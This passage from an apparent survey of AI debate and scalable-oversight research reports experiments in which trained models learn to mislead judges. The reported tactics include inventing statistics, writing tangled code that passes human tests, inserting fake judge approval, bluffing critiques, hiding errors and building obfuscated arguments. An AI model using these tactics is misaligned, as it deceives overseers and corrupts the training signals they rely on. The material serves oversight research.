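All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone can't explain why debate failed in two pairings. Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The judge also checked the critic's statement, for example by running the critic's counterexample through the program by hand. In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statement.

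To see how the two conditions work, suppose a proposer writes 100 programs, 70 correct and 30 wrong. On its own, the judge approves 63 of the correct programs and 18 of the wrong ones:

- F1 for "correct" = 2 × 63 / (2 × 63 + 7 + 18) = 0.83
- F1 for "wrong" = 2 × 12 / (2 × 12 + 18 + 7) = 0.49
- macro-F1 = 0.66

In the same example, a critic would approve 64 of the correct programs and only 9 of the wrong ones, giving it a macro-F1 of 0.82. The critic points out that one of the wrong programs crashes on an empty list. A judge that traces the program with an empty list sees the crash and rejects the program. If the judge checks every objection this way, its score rises to about the critic's 0.82. If it only notes that the critic has raised a concern and then sides with the proposer, its score stays at 0.66. The score also stays at about 0.66 if the critic is no better than the judge and the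 judge adopts the critic's verdicts, because the judge replaces its own mistakes with an equal number of the critic's.

The transcripts fit this account. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judges in the three successful pairings had checked something for themselves in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the small Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic for some of the checking they would otherwise have done themselves.

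It's less clear that the checking caused the gains. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's own, which would also happen if the judge had just copied the critic's verdicts. Copying works as well as checking when the critic is honest and better than the judge. Checking is essential only if the critic might mislead the judge, and nothing in this experiment gave the critic a reason to. The result shows that a weak judge can use a better model's assessment, but it provides little evidence about objection 3, which concerns models that benefit from the judge's errors.

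The experiment also covered only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis within this set, not an established law. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the data can't show whether debate needs both or only one. In principle, an equally good critic could help a judge that checks the critic's reasons, provided the two make different mistakes. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. The experiment was too small to rule out gains of a few points in the two unsuccessful pairings.

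### How competent the judge has to be

A judge seems to need some minimum competence to benefit from debate. Gemma 7B gained nothing, and the judge in the logic debates did worse with debate because it could not follow a correct objection. A judge that is nearly as good as the critic also has little to gain. When Elasky and colleagues gave the same Qwen debates to a judge as large as the debaters, the benefit of the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the score with debate hardly changed (0.83 to 0.84).

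The minimum ability a judge needs can be much lower than the ability to do the task. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of the puzzles alone, yet it gained 14 points when it judged the answers of a model that solved five-eighths. Checking a proposed rule against an example grid is much easier than finding the rule, and the critic could tell the judge which grid to look at. For tasks like this, the scheme removes much of the difficulty because the overseer doesn't need to be able to solve the puzzle.

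If a judge falls below the minimum, the problem becomes building a better one. Training can raise a human judge's competence only so far, while the arguments get harder as the debaters improve. Developers can train a model to judge debates, which Kenton and colleagues suggest because their own judges had no such training. This could be ordinary engineering on tasks with known answers. But developers also have to align the more capable judge, and if it must be nearly as capable as the debaters, most of the original problem remains.

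It is also hard to tell whether a judge is good enough. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The first test requires similar questions with known answers, which are scarce in areas such as the design of scientific experiments. Elasky and colleagues hope their findings carry over to such areas but did not test this.

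Even on code, the tests used to mark answers can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on a widely used set of programming tasks, the researchers found that judges in debates accepted 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Faulty tasks were much of the reason. One description said that a series of dates included both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's approval of them was counted as a mistake. The researchers' automated review of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 57% of them.

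### Blind spots that models share

A critic can only report flaws that it notices, so it helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the judge. In the example of the 30 wrong programs, the judge alone approves 18 and the critic alone approves 9. Suppose the judge can confirm any real flaw that the critic shows it. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the critic will miss about 30% of the 18 programs that fool the judge, so five or six wrong programs get through. If every program that fools the critic also fools the judge, nine get through, even though the critic is just as accurate. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and critic came from the same developer, which may make shared mistakes more likely.

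Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 64% + 4% = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option.

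Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). The preference remained after they controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In debates run by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspected that the judges favoured models from their own family.

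Choosing a judge from another developer may not prevent it from sharing the proposer's mistakes. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of equally capable models from other developers. If this continues, independent critics will become harder to find just as overseers come to depend more on critics. The finding is a correlation based only on multiple-choice questions, and the study included no debates. A judge that shares the proposer's mistake might still correct it once someone points it out. Shared mistakes do the most damage when nobody in the debate notices them, and Goel and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

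### Experts who settle the matter between themselves

If a weak judge can't follow an argument between experts, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, borrowed from human mediation, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they differ. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

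The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. They tried two pairs of experts (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking) and two weak judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B).

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue separately | 57.0% |
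| Experts try to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |
| The better expert's first answer | 64.6% |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set, and the difference was significant in eight. But debate was a weak baseline. On every question, one expert was right and the other was wrong, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. On average, these judges did no better than that after reading the debates. They were more accurate when the experts argued separately, without replying to each other.

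Resolution also did slightly worse than always trusting the better expert, which was the same model in each pair on all three sets of questions. This is because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had almost no effect on the outcome. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607. Its accuracy therefore almost exactly matched how often the experts agreed on the right answer. In the remaining cases, the expert that had been right usually gave way, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. This happened so often with GPT-4o and Claude on the hardest questions that judges scored about 38% after a resolution, compared with about 57% when the two had argued separately. The experts' stated confidence did little to identify these cases, because they were often confident in their wrong answers too.

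Resolution may still be a sensible way to get answers from strong and honest experts, especially when the judge is very weak. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges but lost by about three points for stronger ones. As oversight, though, it depends on an assumption that Jiang and colleagues state openly: that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably. They accept that a dishonest model would defeat either method. In a debate, the opponent at least has a reason to expose a false claim. A judge that accepts whatever two experts agree on can't detect a falsehood they share, so someone must first make sure the experts are honest, which is a large part of what alignment was supposed to achieve.

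## Training models to win debates

In most of these experiments, the debaters were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Training them is the stricter test, because objection 3 is about models trained to win a weaker judge's approval, and amplification is meant to supply a training signal.

Training is a far more thorough search for a judge's weaknesses than picking the best of 16 arguments, as Khan and colleagues did. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, a set of 16 answers will include the trick less than 2% of the time. A training run that samples 500 answers at each of 100 steps will produce it at least about 50 times, and probably far more, because each success makes the trick more frequent. Training can also gradually build up behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced.

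### Training against unaided people

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences. As with CriticGPT, RLHF trains the model to get high scores from a second model that predicts people's verdicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's judgments when they evaluate the answers without help.

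Their models, each with about seven billion parameters, answered questions about short stories or wrote programs for contest problems. For the stories, the reward came from a predictor of human verdicts. One version of the predictor was trained on verdicts on arguments about such stories, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because programmers in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

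People then judged the answers models gave before and after training to 250 questions from each task. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
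| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

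The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made people rely on tests instead of reading it. In one case, its program passed 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but passed every test the human evaluator wrote. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

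Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The team then tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot bad code. It was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward. This is discouraging for informed oversight, because nobody had planted the behaviour that the detector missed.

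As objection 3 predicts for an overseer with no amplification, approval rose but correctness didn't. The models were small and the evaluators had only minutes, but many of the human judgments that developers train on are made just as quickly.

### Training the judge as well

One possible defence is to keep retraining the judge, so that it learns to recognise each new trick. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, earned reward for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, labelled right or wrong, and then trained a prover against it.

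Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds per solution became better at checking its work, although the training signal came only from the small verifier. A prover trained only for correct answers was more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people checked them more slowly and less reliably. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggest that developers could avoid much of it by having one model solve the problem without having to make its solution legible, and training another to rewrite that solution for the verifier.

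Training worked with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's scale, measured by training compute. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, the provers were weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. This may be because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes, but Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen settings.

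Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version closer to ordinary training, in which the prover had no assigned role and only had to convince the verifier. They stopped each round once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and trained the next verifier on the results. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse with each successive round, so updating the verifier, as Leike and colleagues had recommended in 2018, does help. But each update used the correct answers, and an overseer who had those for every problem could reward the model for correctness without a verifier. The method helps with unlabelled problems only if the verifier's skill carries over to them, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

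### Practice against oneself

Debate might protect the judge even when no correct answers are available, because each debater gains by exposing any trick the other has learned. An early attempt at Anthropic to train debaters did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success in 2024, again using stories that the judge could not read.

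The debater, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, first learned to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised by debating itself. For each training debate, the researchers sampled pairs of speeches for the same side. They trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in that side, making larger updates when the difference in confidence was larger. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

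Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to be more persuasive produced no similar gain. The researchers also showed the judge speeches from two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without seeing the other's speech. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single consultant, but the judge still did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

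This is evidence against the claim that training for approval always makes a judge less reliable. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, and half of those answers were wrong. The debaters never had to find the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether debate training makes a model give better answers. The judge could also rely on quotations that software had verified.

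### Better answers, worse verdicts

Later experiments let one debater choose its own answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss a small one in their August 2026 paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which also reports their own, much larger experiment. In the small experiment, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved competition mathematics problems as the proposer and attacked the solutions as the critic. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, then judged whether each solution was correct. The proposer gained when the judge accepted the solution, and the critic gained when the judge rejected it.

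The proposer's accuracy rose more with a critic than with the judge alone, though less than when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions after about 50 training steps, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in harsh, emotional language. The critic would even agree at first that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in the closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with Qwen itself as the judge.

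Answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards each one relative to their average. A judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and only 5% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but correct solutions still get a higher reward on average, so the proposer keeps learning to produce them. The proposer stops learning if the judge rejects everything, and it learns to produce persuasive wrong solutions if the judge accepts those more often than correct ones.

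The results come from one random seed. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the researchers limited its reasoning to under 600 words, a limit that may have created artificial room for improvement. They also spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on the baseline instructions. The results are therefore only tentative evidence that debate improves answers, but better evidence that a critic can learn to exploit a judge. The critics in earlier experiments had no opportunity to learn this.

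### Selection as a stand-in for training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to test debate than full training runs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This takes more than 50,000 model calls and costs about $500 per question, but the researchers can then imitate different amounts of training without generating more text.

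They did this with *best-of-n* selection, in which one draws n answers and keeps the one the judge likes most. If the N answers in a pool run from rank 1 (worst) to rank N (best), the chance of keeping the answer with rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

Raising n for the proposer or the critic imitates training that model to win. In a pool of 50 answers, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10.

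The main experiments used 28 questions, consisting of programming problems, formal mathematical proofs, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. With no critic, stronger selection led the judge to accept more of the programs and proofs but lowered their accuracy. It raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic prevented much of the accuracy loss on programs and proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

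Selecting the critic's most effective attacks made no measurable difference compared with choosing critiques at random. If that held under real training, much of the argument for having two models compete would be in doubt, because a fixed critic would do just as well. But Arcadia Alignment points out that selection starts over on every question, so it can't show a model learning one trick that works on all of them. The debaters also couldn't reason privately, and the judge gave its verdict without reasoning. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

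### Debate against a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran the strongest test so far of debate as a training method. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in AIME, an American competition for school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

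The same model acted as both generator and critic. The generator reasoned privately and then presented a solution. The critic read the solution, also reasoned privately, and presented a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes favoured the generator, the rewards were

generator: r  critic: 1 − r

so six votes out of eight gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third version rewarded the generator for matching the true answer, to estimate how far training could go with a perfect signal. The other versions used the true answers only to measure results.

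On problems that the model had not trained on, peak accuracy was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with true answers. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the baseline and ground truth that debate closes:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This sounds more impressive than the underlying gain of about two points. It also depends on a single training run with true answers. If that run had scored one point higher or lower, the share of the gap recovered would have been about 37% or 57%, respectively. The other figures pool three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

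In the baseline, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because someone training a model on a task without known answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

To track the judge, the researchers used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a correct answers and rejects b, and accepts c wrong answers and rejects d, the coefficient is

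(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. If the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.53. If the generator then learns to be more convincing, so that the judge accepts 68 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.15, even though the generator's reward rises from 75% to 95%. The baseline's coefficient fell throughout training, whereas with debate it stayed stable for much longer.

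### What the generator learned

The baseline generator used obvious tricks. It filled its solutions with approving comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem faulty. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

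In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator's solution always put letter 9 first after lunch and gave the answer 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be done or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The judge accepted the solution, which also included claims that Bob, the critic's name in the debates, couldn't find flaws, that the judge follows the argument, and that this was an "easy win".

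With debate, the generator did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. A good critique could be very brief. In one debate, the generator calculated the minimum of an expression by assuming that a sum could take its lowest conceivable value. The critic replied that an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution at that value. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

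In these cases, debate removed a real difficulty for the judge, who only had to confirm the mistake about the minimum, for example, rather than find it. Debate also beat two other ways of making the judge's work easier. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to even faster hacking. Making the generator split its solution into short numbered steps, much like the decomposition that amplification originally relied on, lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

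### A weaker judge and a longer debate

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline generator hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the resulting decline, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, training against the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training against the normal judge with only a critique. Early tests with the normal judge found no benefit from adding the reply.

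This matters for the difficulty claim because a longer debate compensated for much of the weakness of a judge that could do little alone. Elasky and colleagues could not show this with a single critique. The debates were unpleasant to read. The critic mostly bluffed, invented quotations from the solution, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters, and the generator answered in the same style. The judge gave more attention to the mathematics after hearing both, but not because either had become a careful guide to it.

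### Instructions to mislead

In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. Accuracy was very low at first, and the model sometimes wrote that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. During training it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a model with normal instructions.

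This happened in the baseline as well as with debate, so it mainly shows that a reward can override an instruction. Debate held up better only later, when the baseline began to hack the judge. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors or the judge from believing it, but the generator's accuracy still rose about as much as before.

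Kenton, Janzer and colleagues call this a mild test and leave learned misbehaviour for future work. The instruction was easy to unlearn because following it reduced the model's reward, since solving the problem was a simpler way to convince the judge than defending a wrong answer. An aim acquired during earlier training would not necessarily reduce reward. The model could solve every mathematics problem correctly and act on the aim only in situations that the training never covers, so the judge and the critic would have nothing to object to. This is close to Yudkowsky's X-and-only-X problem, and these experiments provide no evidence about it.

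### Why the critic had to learn too

In early tests, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that improving the critic made no measurable difference.

A further experiment suggests how both could be right. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the models that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. For the models that learned from the judge, the gap in reward between old and new problems was smaller. This is probably because mathematical skill depends on the problem, whereas a confident tone, if it sways the judge at all, will sway it on any problem. Over a long training run, a generator could similarly learn what a fixed critic always overlooks.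 With selection among 50 solutions, it can't apply what it learned on one question to the next. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the DeepMind paper gives few details of its trials with fixed critics.

The researchers also trained a critic separately, with access to the true answers. It learned reasonably well when trained to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when trained to bring the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or reluctant to change its mind. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between the flaws a model could detect and those its critiques conveyed to a person.

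### Limits on the critic

The main result depends on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, a restriction that the theory of debate doesn't include. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues now think that debate training will probably produce a hacked judge unless something constrains the players. The limit didn't make critics honest either. Some were told to confirm correct solutions and others to attack, but by the end of training both groups behaved the same way and rarely conceded anything.

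Objection 3 therefore applies to the critic as well. Adding a critic stops the generator from exploiting the judge, but the critic must then be kept from exploiting it too. This problem looks easier, at least in mathematics, where a word limit was enough to contain it. But the researchers knew the true answers, so they could see that accuracy held up with the limit and collapsed without it. On a task without known answers, a developer might still notice that the critic was winning every debate, but could miss a less obvious imbalance. The researchers suggest checking progress on such tasks with a stronger model kept out of training. That works only while a stronger model exists and people have reason to trust it.

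In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which accompanies the paper, the researchers reply that the critic doesn't need to be honest, because after training they keep only the generator's first answer and discard everything else. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence lawyer, who should make the best possible case whether or not the client is guilty. The generator's solutions have to be unusually clear and correct to survive such attacks.

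This reply answers part of the worry. False attacks do limited damage if they hurt wrong answers more than right ones, and the accuracy figures suggest that they did. But the generator and the critic are the same network, and half of its training teaches it to bluff. The researchers measured whether this affected the accuracy of its solutions, not whether it made the model more willing to deceive people in other settings. They also say that the critic's behaviour did not reassure them, and that limiting the length of its output may prevent it from explaining real but complicated flaws.

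Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, which a word limit can't ensure. Two copies of a model that was already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. The method therefore starts with a model that is not yet misaligned enough to do this, and is meant to keep it that way. This requires less than the finished, aligned superintelligence that Yudkowsky thought amplification would need, but someone still has to establish before training begins that the model meets this condition.

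Competition mathematics is also unusually well suited to short critiques, because every problem has a single right answer and one sentence can often identify the step that fails. But the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not just whether the reasoning was sound, so finding a bad step did not always settle the verdict. Research plans and policy proposals have no final answer to check, and it may be much harder to tell a sound critique of them from a merely persuasive one. If an argument is long enough, even an honest critic with unlimited space may know that something is wrong but be unable to say where.

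## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

An opponent protects the judge from a false argument only if it can find the flaw. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a debater can often build a false argument in which neither side knows where the mistake is. They called this an *obfuscated argument* and had no fix for it.

### Debates about physics

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe trials where people debated physics problems about icebergs, circular train tracks and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

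At first, dishonest debaters used simpler tricks, such as making an ambiguous claim and later picking whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano stopped this with *cross-examination*. In a debate between models, the software can save a copy of a debater when it makes a claim. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant, and the copy can't tailor its answer because it doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. People can't be copied, so in one version of the human trials, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead. A dishonest debater then had to settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction.

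A debater can settle every detail of a long argument without knowing which one is wrong, so settling the details doesn't always expose the flaw as intended. In that case, cross-examination finds no contradiction, and an opponent who also doesn't know where the flaw is has nothing specific to attack.

Such arguments are easy to build in formal logic. Suppose a debater must defend a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, that nobody present can check, and claims that A is true and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement that nobody can check. This gives four claims, and after seven rounds there are 128, still with only one false. The physics debaters did something similar less formally, by repeatedly choosing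 a plausible subclaim that had about a 50% chance of being true if their answer was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied.

The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments for comparison. Each already had more than 20 claims, many of which could have undermined the whole argument if wrong. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim.

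### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is false. The opponent may challenge one step, which the judge checks without error. The opponent can only guess, so it finds the false step 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge correctly rules that the challenged step is true, and the debater defending the false conclusion wins.

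A sceptical judge does no better. If the judge starts out thinking that a sound argument and an obfuscated one are equally likely, then after one step passes the check, the probability that the argument is obfuscated is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49.7%

The opponent can insist that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Repeating the debate helps only slowly. If the opponent makes a fresh guess each time, it takes 69 debates to have an even chance of finding the false step among 100, and about 300 to have a 95% chance. Checking all 100 steps would be less work for the judge, but a real argument might have millions.

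Every ruling the judge makes here is right, unlike in judge hacking, so retraining the judge or limiting the length of critiques, which helped in the experiments on debate training, would not help. Examining the dishonest model's internals might show that it doesn't represent its conclusion as true, but could not show where the flaw is, because the model can't locate it either. A more capable opponent would find more flaws, but an equally capable dishonest debater could base its argument on harder questions.

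A reader suggested that the opponent could argue that the whole argument looks suspicious, which sometimes works. For example, a quick test can prove that a very large number has factors even if nobody can find them. A dishonest debater could claim that the number has no factors below some value and none above it. The opponent can't say which claim is false, but can explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test, so failing to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think this example would defeat debate. The physics arguments were harder to expose. A reply in the comments, apparently from Barnes, says that an expert may distrust an approach only because, after working on many physics problems, they feel it will get messy. The expert can't easily justify that feeling to a judge.

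Amplification has this problem too, as a separate reply in the comments explains. A model can split a question into subquestions that it doesn't know how to answer, and an overseer can't always distinguish this from a good split without expanding the entire tree of subquestions.

Christiano had hoped that debaters could explore small parts of a huge argument to show that the whole could be trusted. He and Barnes now thought that this works only if the argument is small enough to search, or so robust that only many flaws could make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience, yet unable to write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

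### Writing out every step

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, in language the judge can follow. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a result with a similar limit. Earlier theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find a flaw. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the debaters have realistic computing power and the judge does far less work than they do. Under the theorem's assumptions, the judge can verify any computation the debaters could feasibly carry out, with a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

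In the 100-step example, the first debater would have to write each step in enough detail for a careful person to judge it. The opponent can then check every step and point to the false one, and the judge looks only at that step.

This removes most of the judge's work, but the models must be able to write out all their reasoning in a form that people could check. For a large change to a computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece works. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, the bottom level has a million claims. Writing all this out may be feasible for some software and mathematics. But a model may have no such reasoning behind knowledge it picked up from patterns in data, and producing it could be as hard as the original problem.

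### Making the other side find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later worked with three other researchers on a game that leaves most of the argument unwritten. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one model, the *prover*, defends an answer, and the other, the *estimator*, only has to give probabilities. The game goes as follows:

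1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
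4. The prover gains if the new probabilities imply that the old one was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the game returns to step 2. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The prover's average reward in each round is

w × s × (new probability − old probability)

where s is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high", and 0 if it said "about right". The weight w grows at each level. If the estimator calls a claim 90% likely and then gives probabilities for the subclaims that make it only 60% likely, a prover that said "too high" earns 0.3w. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

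An estimator facing the argument with 100 steps can state that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, without having to find it. Each step is then 99% likely to be true, and the conclusion is still false. To gain on average, the prover has to find a step where 99% is wrong. If it picks one at random and says "too low", it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing, and not knowing where the flaw is no longer helps it.

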